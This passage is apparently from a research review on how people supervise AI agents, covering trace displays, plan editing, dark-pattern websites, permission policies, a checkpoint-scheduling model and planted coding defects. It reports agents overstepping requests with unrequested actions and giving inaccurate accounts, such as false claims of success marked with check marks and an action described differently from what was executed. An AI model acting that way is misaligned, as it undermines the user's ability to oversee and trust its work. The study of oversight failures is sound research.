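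Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers added the marks by hand, copying the agent's own claims, including the false ones, but a user could easily mistake them for independent checks. One participant was wary of this and remarked that a check mark leaves no room for doubt. The researchers did not test a version without the marks, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

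The checklist also gave people more material that could seem reasonable. Participants in this study cited a reasonable process less often when they accepted a wrong answer, but one person who felt the results were correct said that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

Participants often checked the parts of an answer that were easy to verify. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, and four compared the text with the screenshots. They could still miss an error elsewhere in the run. In the museum example, repeating the subtraction would not reveal that the agent had started from the wrong ticket prices. Judging whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough was even harder. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

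Many participants also redid the task in the browser. Someone who finds the answer independently doesn't depend much on either display, and the researchers suggest that this may have evened out performance between the two. If so, the new display might help or hurt people more when they rely on the trace alone. Several participants said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

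### Two later displays

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) recorded how people moved between an agent's answer and the browser. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to identify the web pages an agent relied on. It then reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters in place, so a user who spots a wrong filter can change it there. Fourteen participants did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a baseline that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both versions included a step-by-step record of the run. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer, so the study measured whether people could fix mistakes as well as catch them.

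In 24% of the baseline tasks they got right, participants went straight to the browser and redid the work from the start. Nobody did this in the tasks they got right with HANSEL. Participants completed half of those tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 for the baseline.

The results resemble Microsoft's. With HANSEL, the average time for correct submissions fell from 168 seconds to 130, and average confidence over all tasks rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Participants corrected 67.9% of the wrong answers with HANSEL and 60.7% with the baseline, which works out to 19 and 17 of 28. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant (p = 0.29). Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so their figures cannot confirm that the extra confidence was misplaced. However, some participants checked that the agent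 had taken the expected actions and then accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a system that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, half with the diagram and half with the ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

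The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, whereas participants in Microsoft's controlled study had to decide whether anything was wrong. VibeTrace's diagram also marks failed steps, such as a command the system rejected, in red. An estimated ticket price is not a failed step, so a user looking for red marks would have no reason to check it.

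## Supervising an agent while it works: comparisons of oversight designs

A user who supervises an agent while it works has a chance to stop a payment or a disclosure of personal data before it happens. The user also has some influence over how many mistakes the agent makes.

### Fewer errors or more corrections

Chen and colleagues compared four oversight strategies by having 48 people supervise computer-use agents on live websites. The strategies differ in delegation structure and engagement level. Delegation structure is how the user hands work to the agent, for instance by agreeing on a whole plan or by allowing one action at a time. Engagement level is how much the user takes part once the work is under way. The two can vary separately, since a user who approves a plan can then leave the agent alone or follow every step. In Magentic-UI, co-planning is mainly part of the delegation structure,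 while action guards raise engagement at particular moments.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at correcting visible problematic actions as strongly or as reliably.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose three designs handle the same 100 tasks:

| Design | Problematic actions | Share the user corrects | Corrections the user makes | Problems left |
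|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Better plans | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Better display | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |

Better plans and a better display each halve the number of problems left at the end, but the user with the better display has to make three times as many corrections. If the user stops watching, 20 problems remain with better plans and 40 with the better display. On unfamiliar websites where the agent's plans no longer help, the user with better plans faces 40 problems again and leaves 20 uncorrected, while the user with the better display still leaves only 10. The plan-based strategies in Chen and colleagues' experiment resemble the "better plans" row more than the "better display" row.

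The correction rate is also harder to measure when few errors arise. In the example, it is based on 20 errors with better plans and 40 with the basic design, so a real improvement in users' vigilance could more easily go undetected. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Suppose half of the basic design's 40 errors are easy, and users correct 70% of those but only 30% of the rest. If better plans remove all the easy errors, the correction rate drops from 50% to 30%, even though users are just as observant. A strategy may therefore change people's vigilance even if the correction rate stays flat.

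According to participants, one reason interventions failed was that people had the controls to step in but did not recognise during the run that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy scored best on all the subjective measures. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on the context.

### What happened when people edited the plan

The plan-based strategies could have reduced errors because people improved the plans, or because an agent with an agreed plan makes fewer mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested what people contributed. Its 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current agents use.

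The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. The researchers assigned each participant to take part in planning, execution, both or neither. Those involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each proposed action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

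Three of the six original plans had flaws. In the currency task, the plan put the user's two intended transactions into one step. The agent performs only one action per step, so it would leave out one of the transactions. Participants could prevent this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

This table gives the share of participants in each group who ended with a correct result:

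| Task | Original plan, scored 1–5 | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

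Editing the plan helped a few people in the currency task. Judging from the percentages, 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who couldn't. But editing also spoiled good plans. In the alarm task, about 92% of people who couldn't edit the plan got a correct result, compared with 79% of those who could, a loss about as large as the gain in the currency task.

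The plan scores show the same pattern. Editing raised the average score only in the currency task, from 2.0 to about 2.3. It lowered the average in the repair task and in all three tasks that began with a perfect plan, and made no significant difference in the credit-card task. These figures may slightly understate how much editing lowered scores, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

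Most participants intervened, but they had difficulty knowing what to change. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 people involved in execution changed at least one of the agent's actions.

### Distrust of the plan and of the result

In the study by He and colleagues, all participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that had the top score or distrusted any other plan. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, everyone saw the same originals, so the calibration figures can be converted into a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. Participants in these groups distrusted both flawed and good plans about 13% of the time, so their distrust gave no indication of which plans had flaws.

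This result is striking, but the measure has a weakness. The question was about the outcome, which didn't always follow from the plan's score. The flawed credit-card plan still led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan had a perfect score but led to a correct result in only 6% of these runs, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most participants trusted that plan and were counted as well calibrated.

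The currency task doesn't have this ambiguity, because nobody in these two groups got a correct result. About 16% distrusted the plan, and about 46% distrusted the execution afterward. People seem to have noticed the errors, and not just been suspicious in general, since only about 10% distrusted the execution in the fully automatic flight task, where almost every booking was correct.

Yet none of the people who recognised the problem in the currency task could fix it, because the interface had no way to add the missing transaction as a new step once execution had begun. Even those who approved every action could only change the action for an existing step. If distrust counts as catching the error, the catch rate almost tripled between the plan and the result, while the correction rate stayed at zero.

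In the trip task, the interface did let participants correct the agent, because they could reject the itinerary it had chosen. Of the 124 people involved in execution, 28 ended with a correct result, compared with 6 of the 124 who were not involved, so most people who could intervene still ended up with the wrong trip. Checking an itinerary took some care, because the request included dates, times, seven places or activities, and a limit on hotel prices.

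He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, but the evidence is mixed. Among people who had edited the plan, those who also supervised the execution did better in five of the six tasks, perhaps because they could repair some of the harm their edits had done. Among people who worked from the original plan, supervision helped only in the trip task, and accuracy was the same or slightly lower in the other five. When the researchers excluded the plans that editing had made worse, involvement in execution significantly improved the result only in the trip task.

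People involved in both planning and execution reported a heavier mental load. People were also less confident about a stage when they were involved in it. Their involvement did not improve how well their trust matched the quality of the plan or the correctness of the result.

### Web pages designed to mislead

The agent caused the mistakes in He and colleagues' study, but a website can also cause them through dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. One had a consent box already ticked, another had a confusingly worded question about data sharing, and a third slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. An error occurred only if the agent or the person fell for the dark pattern.

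The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. Four were general language models connected to a browser through the Browser Use framework. Three of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in the cart but went on to the checkout anyway. OpenAI's Operator, a product built to control a browser, was the most cautious agent. It avoided 11 patterns and stopped to ask the user for confirmation in the other five.

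In the second phase, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator at work, shown beside a text account of its plan. The study counted letting the video play as approval and skipping it as disagreement. Each pattern's figure comes from about 10 to 12 people, so one person's choice changes it by eight to ten percentage points.

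Across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues say supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone had already avoided the pattern, and a decline in two.

The rise from 72% to 85% is weak evidence that people watching an agent catch more than people working alone, because Operator had avoided the pattern without help in 11 of the 16 tasks. If the recordings show the same behaviour, a supervisor could succeed in those tasks by letting the video play. For these 11 patterns, average avoidance was 90% for people alone and 98% for supervisors, and the agent's competence is enough to explain that difference.

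In the five remaining tasks, Operator had left the decision to the user:

| Dark pattern | What the page does | People alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects a harmful setting in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | Uses confusing wording to obtain consent | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Pushes the user to communicate or reveal information | 25% | 50% |
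| Hidden information | Disguises relevant details or makes them look unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, people working alone avoided these five patterns 33% of the time, and supervisors avoided them 54% of the time. This is better evidence that supervision helped, although supervisors still approved the manipulation almost half the time. Their success also depended on whether the page looked unusual. Participants often saw registration as normal, and one said that some websites require a login before anyone can post. A prompt does little to help such a user, who sees the account request and considers it legitimate.

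Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure false alarms. Participants often ended a task when the agent had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This let them avoid the manipulation without necessarily identifying it, but it would have stopped useful work on a website without dark patterns.

### What supervision cost in attention

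Participants avoided more dark patterns when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they reported noticing them less often. They said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The interviews suggest how this small difference could arise. Four participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two checked only the one tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

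Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. A person shopping alone has to look at several products to choose one, and may notice a misleading claim while doing so. A supervisor can judge whether the agent clicked the button correctly without considering whether it should have chosen that product. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags but later returned to the website and realised that they might be too small.

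The display added to the difficulty. Eight people described switching between the text and the video, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the interface showed its actions but not its reasons. This guessing took some of their attention away from the website.

These participants also watched recordings, with no real money or data at risk, and could not take over the browser to change a setting as a user of a live agent might. The avoidance rates therefore show whether people would let the agent continue, but give little evidence of whether they could fix a mistake and still complete the task.

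### When people approve what the agent should not do

An agent can cause problems by doing more than the user asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) tested three ways of controlling this. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review actions automatically. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

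Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent wanted to act. The number of prompts fell from 18 per person to an average of 10.9, but the group with rules blocked less overreach than the other two groups, by 20.1 percentage points compared with the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and by 14.5 points compared with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8).

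Judging from the 140 rules, this group had 35 people. Together they faced 245 actions that went beyond the task, and 148 of these (about 60%) went ahead. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A person approved the other 133, so people had a chance to stop most of the actions that went ahead.

Adding the published difference to this group's result suggests that people who were asked to approve every action blocked only roughly 60% of the overreach. Yan compared whole designs that differ in several ways, so we cannot tell which feature made people with rules more willing to approve. Some participants may also have noticed that an action was outside the request but approved it because it seemed useful.

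### Why the results differ

The four experiments seem to disagree about whether the design of oversight affects people's ability to stop problems. Part of the disagreement comes from what each could measure:

| Study | What participants supervised | What counted as a problem | Could their choices change which problems arose later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An agent on live websites | The agent's problematic actions | Yes |
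| He and colleagues | An agent using simulated tools | Flawed plans and incorrect results | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of Operator | Dark patterns on every website | No, except by ending the task |
| Yan | A scripted day of 18 actions | Seven actions outside the assigned task | No |

Yan found clear differences between designs in how much overreach people stopped, whereas Chen and colleagues found that strategies affected people's exposure to problematic actions more reliably than the correction of those actions. But Yan's script gave everyone the same seven problems, so the designs could differ only in how many problems people blocked. On a live website, a strategy can also reduce exposure by preventing problematic actions from arising.

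Two studies appear to conflict over planning. Chen and colleagues associate plan-based strategies with fewer problematic actions, while He and colleagues found that people who edited plans made good plans worse and seldom fixed bad ones. But the agent in He and colleagues' experiment worked from a plan in all four groups, so the experiment compared edited plans with unedited ones. The two results could both be right if an agent makes fewer mistakes simply because it has a clear plan to follow, even when the user adds little to it.

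Differences between the tasks could also explain the conflict. To split a step so that the agent performs two transactions, a user has to know how that particular agent works. People may be much better at corrections such as telling an agent to use weekend ticket prices, which require knowing only what the user wants. A stronger model might also write fewer plans with structural flaws, leaving users to supply preferences instead of debugging the steps.

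Tang and colleagues' improvement from 72% to 85% is also consistent with the flat average in He and colleagues' study, because the baselines differ. Tang and colleagues compared a person supervising an agent with a person working alone, so the agent's own competence counted towards the improvement. The study by He and colleagues compared a supervised agent with an unsupervised one.

The type of error also limits what any plan can prevent. A user can in principle spot a missing transaction in a plan, but can't see a ticked consent box until the agent reaches the page. "Buy one pack of rubbish bags" is a good step whether the website is honest or manipulative. Plans are therefore a promising way to reduce mistakes about the user's request, but a weak defence against hazards that appear only during the run.

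Supervision during the run can also fail. In the currency task, participants had no control that could add the missing transaction. With forced registration, they often did not recognise that creating an account was optional. Having the agent stop more often for such decisions would not, by itself, have solved either problem.

Researchers could measure how much of the benefit of planning comes from people by giving the same live agent to three groups. The first group would have no plan, the second would have a plan they could only read, and the third would have a plan they could edit. Any drop in problematic actions from the first group to the second would come from having the plan, and any further drop in the third would come from the users' edits.

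## How often the interface should ask the user to check

A user who can correct an agent while it works still has to know when to check. If a travel agent selects the wrong arrival date early on and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo every booking that depended on the date. Chen and colleagues tested a strategy called Action Confirmation, in which the user confirms each action. This limits rework but takes time and attention. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users approve everything automatically because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of the agent OpenClaw objected to questions about steps they had already approved and to questions that reached them where they couldn't answer, but not to approval itself.

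Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of user checks as a scheduling problem, looking for the checkpoints that minimise the total time to complete a task correctly.

### How eight people checked their agents

Eight people took part in an initial exploratory study to inform the design. Each used existing agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and playing the cooking video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step in the first task and only the final result in the other four, thinking aloud as they worked.

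Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. One participant found checking everything no better, saying, "I'd rather do it myself." Six said that even when they could take control at any time, they were unsure when to look.

Zhou and colleagues observed a pattern they call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Participants first compared the final screenshot with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole run, then went through it from the beginning to find the faulty step. They told the agent how to fix that step and waited while it redid the rest. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis and 33 included correction. In two trials, people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves because the errors were minor.

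In the most frequent error, the agent described one action but executed another. In one run, the activity list showed the agent clicking July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. A user who reads only the list will not see this error, no matter how often the agent asks for confirmation.

Participants failed to identify an existing error in five trials. Two involved hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The other three were in Overcooked. These participants noticed the unexpected result, but while diagnosing it they overlooked the original error because the agent had kept working and they expected it to correct itself later. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 runs contained an error, so the catch rate can't be calculated.

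### The model

The model applies to tasks where the result is clearly right or wrong and an early error spoils everything after it. For simplicity, the version below gives every step the same accuracy and timings, though the original allows them to vary:

T(i, j) = C + p^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The variables are:

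- T(i, j): the expected time to finish the task if the user last confirmed step i and next checks at step j
- p: the probability that the agent performs a step correctly
- C: the time to confirm a result at a checkpoint
- D: the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- F: the time to tell the agent how to fix the faulty step
- R: the time the agent takes to redo one step
- V(j): the shortest expected time to finish from step j, with the best choice of later checkpoints

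The user always spends C on the check. If all the steps since the last check are correct, the task continues from j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the model schedules the next check from m − 1. The model leaves out the time for the agent's first attempt because it is the same under every schedule. An algorithm finds the best next checkpoint from each position by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

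In this model, the agent never recovers from an error by itself, but the Overcooked players expected their agent to recover. If an agent often does recover, some early interruptions will take up the user's time without preventing anything.

### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent has a ten-step task and gets each step right 90% of the time. Checking a result takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10. These timings come from Zhou and colleagues' image-editing simulation, which used an accuracy of 91%. The example leaves out F, as their algorithm does, because with perfect checks the user has to correct every error whatever the schedule. The checkpoints stay fixed, so after a redo the user checks again at the same point.

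Let A be the expected time for a one-step interval and B the time for a two-step interval:

A = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + A), so A ≈ 12.6 seconds

B = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 20 + B) + 0.09 × (6 + 10 + A), so B ≈ 16.5 seconds

In the second equation, 0.1 is the chance that the first step is wrong. If so, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes both, and the interval starts again. The chance that only the second step is wrong is 0.09. In that case, the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes the second, and one step is left to confirm.

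Checking every step therefore adds about 126 seconds to the agent's first attempt (10 × 12.6), and checking every second step adds 83 (5 × 16.5). The same method gives 96 seconds for one check at the end, 73 for checks after steps 5 and 10, and 72 for checks after steps 4, 7 and 10. Three checks add the least time, though barely less than two. The full algorithm, which can move later checkpoints after an error, starts with the same three and reduces the added time to 71 seconds.

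The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when per-step accuracy is 70% or lower, but only one check at the end when it is 99%. An agent that completes 90% of such tasks without help gets about 99.3% of steps right (0.9^(1/16)), so intermediate checks may not save time. A payment may still need a check, because the simulations account only for time, not the harm an error can do.

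### What the controlled experiment measured

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task:

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Planted error | Time saved with intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | Doesn't replace an out-of-stock item | 17.4% |
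| Image editing | 12 | 91% | Selects the wrong area, so an object stays in the picture | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | Goes to the wrong ingredient dispenser | 15.6% |

Each participant did every kind of task once with each schedule, plus one error-free trial. The researchers planted errors early, midway or late in the run, except in the shorter shopping task, where they planted them only early or late. At each check, participants could open the agent's past steps and mark the first wrong one, which made the agent redo everything from that step.

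Participants took an average of 228.9 seconds to finish with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with one final check. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants spent more time confirming results, but a 17% drop in diagnosis time and a 22% drop in redo time outweighed this. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred one final check, and two had no preference.

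The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The main comparison covers three pairs of trials per participant and appears to leave out the error-free trial because it had no matching pair. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks in those runs would only add time.

Zhou and colleagues also published no measure of how many errors participants missed at a check. In the survey, 81% agreed that intermediate confirmation reduced errors, but this is an opinion about the design, not a measure of how many errors they caught. The average check took 38% less time with the intermediate schedule, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to participants having fewer recent steps to consider. Participants may also have checked less carefully, which can't be ruled out without knowing what share of errors they caught.

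### Does a user who checks find the error?

In the model, once the user confirms a result, every earlier step counts as correct, and later diagnosis starts from that point. A mistaken approval therefore lets the error through and directs later searches away from it.

Other studies contradict this assumption. In the first trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people supervising a live agent missed small but consequential errors. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% when the prompt came with a full log, and 24.2% when it came with a summary of the consequences.

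How much checking a system appears to need can depend on the share of mistakes reviewers are assumed to catch. *READY or Not* (2026) models the deployment of agents in businesses using an explicitly assumed success rate for human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raises the average share of cases that need review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%.

### The example when a check catches half the errors

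The effect on the ten-step example depends on why users miss errors. One possibility is random misses, where a user has a 50% chance of noticing a wrong result at each check and may notice at the next check what they missed at the last. Another is blind spots, where users always recognise half of the errors and never recognise the other half, such as a ticked box that looks normal to them. This table gives the time added to the agent's first attempt and the share of tasks that end with an uncaught error:

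| Checks after steps | Perfect checks: time | Random misses: time | Random misses: wrong at end | Blind spots: time | Blind spots: wrong at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 96 s | 45 s | 42% | 52 s | 42% |
| 5 and 10 | 73 s | 56 s | 33% | 45 s | 42% |
| 4, 7 and 10 | 72 s | 70 s | 26% | 50 s | 42% |
| Every second step | 83 s | 90 s | 19% | 65 s | 42% |
| Every step | 126 s | 138 s | 10% | 112 s | 42% |

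If users miss errors at random, a single check at the end is fastest, but only because users spend no time fixing errors they don't notice. Minimising time therefore makes sense only if uncaught errors carry a time penalty. Checking every second step takes about 20 seconds longer than checking three times and cuts the share of wrong results from 26% to 19%, so the extra checks are worthwhile if a wrong result wastes more than about five minutes of the user's time. If it wastes more than about nine minutes, checking every step is better still.

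When users have blind spots, the best number of checks falls instead, from three to two. Users can act on only half of the errors, so each check prevents less rework. Adding checks doesn't reduce the 42% of tasks that end wrong, because users would approve the same errors every time.

Real users probably have both kinds of misses. Yan's experiment on overreach suggests that whether people stop an action depends heavily on what type of action it is. Among people who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 of 34 let it announce their trip publicly. Some may have approved the call because they thought it was useful. Asking them again would probably not have changed many answers.

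An agent interface could combine brief checks during a run with a more demanding one before a payment. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method for long computations in which hardware faults can corrupt data without warning. One of the quick checks it considers catches about half of these errors. The method uses quick checks during the computation but always includes a thorough one before the results are saved, so that an error missed earlier can't get into the saved copy. However, no human check is guaranteed to find every error, and the demanding check would have to give users evidence they could recognise.

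More frequent checks also give users more chances to reject correct work. Berrade, Scarf and colleagues, in *Imperfect inspection and replacement of a system with a defective state*, show that inspecting equipment more often can make it less reliable if inspectors sometimes replace good parts and the replacements may be faulty. An agent that redoes a correct step can likewise introduce a new error. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about 8% of legitimate requests when shown the conventional prompt. If users rejected correct results at that rate, independently at each check, an error-free run would have a 23% chance of at least one needless redo with three checks and 58% with ten.

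## Planted defects in a coding agent's work: where checking breaks down

A check of an agent's work can expose an error only if it covers the part that is wrong. In a study of people using a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded which checks people made, whether those checks could have exposed the planted defect, and whether people understood the results. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

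### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 people about how they use AI assistants. The interviewees described accepting plausible output and realising only afterwards that they hadn't examined it. Programming was the example they gave most readily. It also suits an experiment, because researchers can test objectively whether code is correct.

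The researchers recruited 44 people, used six for a pilot and excluded two with incomplete sessions. The 36 in the main study were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python. Six called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each participant did six short tasks, such as merging class times or totalling a member's charges.

In each task, the participant read a brief and asked the agent to write one function, which the agent put straight into the file. The participant could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. Before the participant could hand the function over, it had to pass the pre-merge checks, which were automatic tests whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

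| Condition | The agent's first version | Pre-merge checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a less obvious requirement | Pass |
| Visible failure | Obviously wrong, such as an empty list | Fail, with a comment that points out the problem |

Participants did three tasks in each of two rounds, one under each condition. The published group sizes are consistent with six people doing each of the six possible orders of conditions. Each participant had the same order in both rounds but a different set of tasks, and the researchers varied which set came first. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done in broader tests. Outcomes are recorded for 71 of the 72 silent-defect tasks.

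### Which tests expose a missing refund

In the billing task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds. This table shows what four tests would produce, using invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 | No |
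| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $15 | $25 | $40 | Yes |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

The second test can't expose this defect because the correct and faulty versions give the same total. It is still a sensible test, since cancelled charges are part of the brief and could easily go wrong. The full refund is the easiest test to interpret because the balance should be zero. With a partial refund, the participant has to work out the expected total first, and someone who only asks whether $40 looks plausible could accept it. A participant could also find the defect without testing, by reading the code that handles refunds.

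The defect in the class-times task was narrower. The function had to merge overlapping bookings for the same room, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If one class runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and the next from 10:00 to 11:00, the faulty code returns a single booking from 9:00 to 11:00. It handles classes that overlap or have a break between them correctly.

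*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends finding gaps like this in a set of tests by deliberately breaking the code, for instance by reversing a "less than" sign, and seeing whether any test fails. If someone had put the back-to-back error into a correct version of the class-times function, the pre-merge checks would still have passed, showing the developer that they didn't cover that case.

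The six silent defects differed greatly in how often participants corrected them:

| Task | Silent defect | Corrected | Average confidence, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts (class times) | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Lists a member in only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
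| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

With about 12 people per task, these rates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 35% for Conflicts and 47% to 91% for Billing. Even so, with six defects like the one in Billing, the overall correction rate would probably have been well above 39%.

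The share of silent defects corrected also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. The six beginners corrected two silent defects between them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### From a check to a correction

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 cases through the stages of checking:

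| Stage | Both rounds (71 cases) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Corrected it by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Corrected it by any route | 28 (39%) | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

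Participants failed to correct 43 defects, and 29 of these failures (two-thirds) occurred between the first two stages. In six of the 29, participants relied on the required checks alone. In the other 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five of the remaining 14 cases, participants tested a plausible but unrelated risk, as with the cancelled charges. In another five, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in the last four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

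In the published counts, the 23 generic cases and 40 relevant ones add up to 63, not 65. The missing two are probably the defects that participants corrected in another way, because the 43 failures then add up exactly. In one place, Dissanayake and colleagues attribute both of these corrections to reading and editing the code, but in another they attribute one of them to a generic check. If someone asked the agent to look again and it repaired the code, they may not have recognised the error themselves. The catch rate is therefore 42% if neither person recognised the defect and 45% if both did.

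The researchers also had to judge which checks counted as relevant. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, and the two agreed 75% of the time. The distinction between generic and relevant checks is therefore approximate, and much less reliable than the count of corrected defects.

Participants' main difficulty was deciding what to test. Once they had evidence of the defect, they usually recognised it (30 of 35) and then fixed it (26 of 30). Unlike the people in He and colleagues' currency task, they could repair what they noticed, either by editing the file themselves or by telling the agent what to change.

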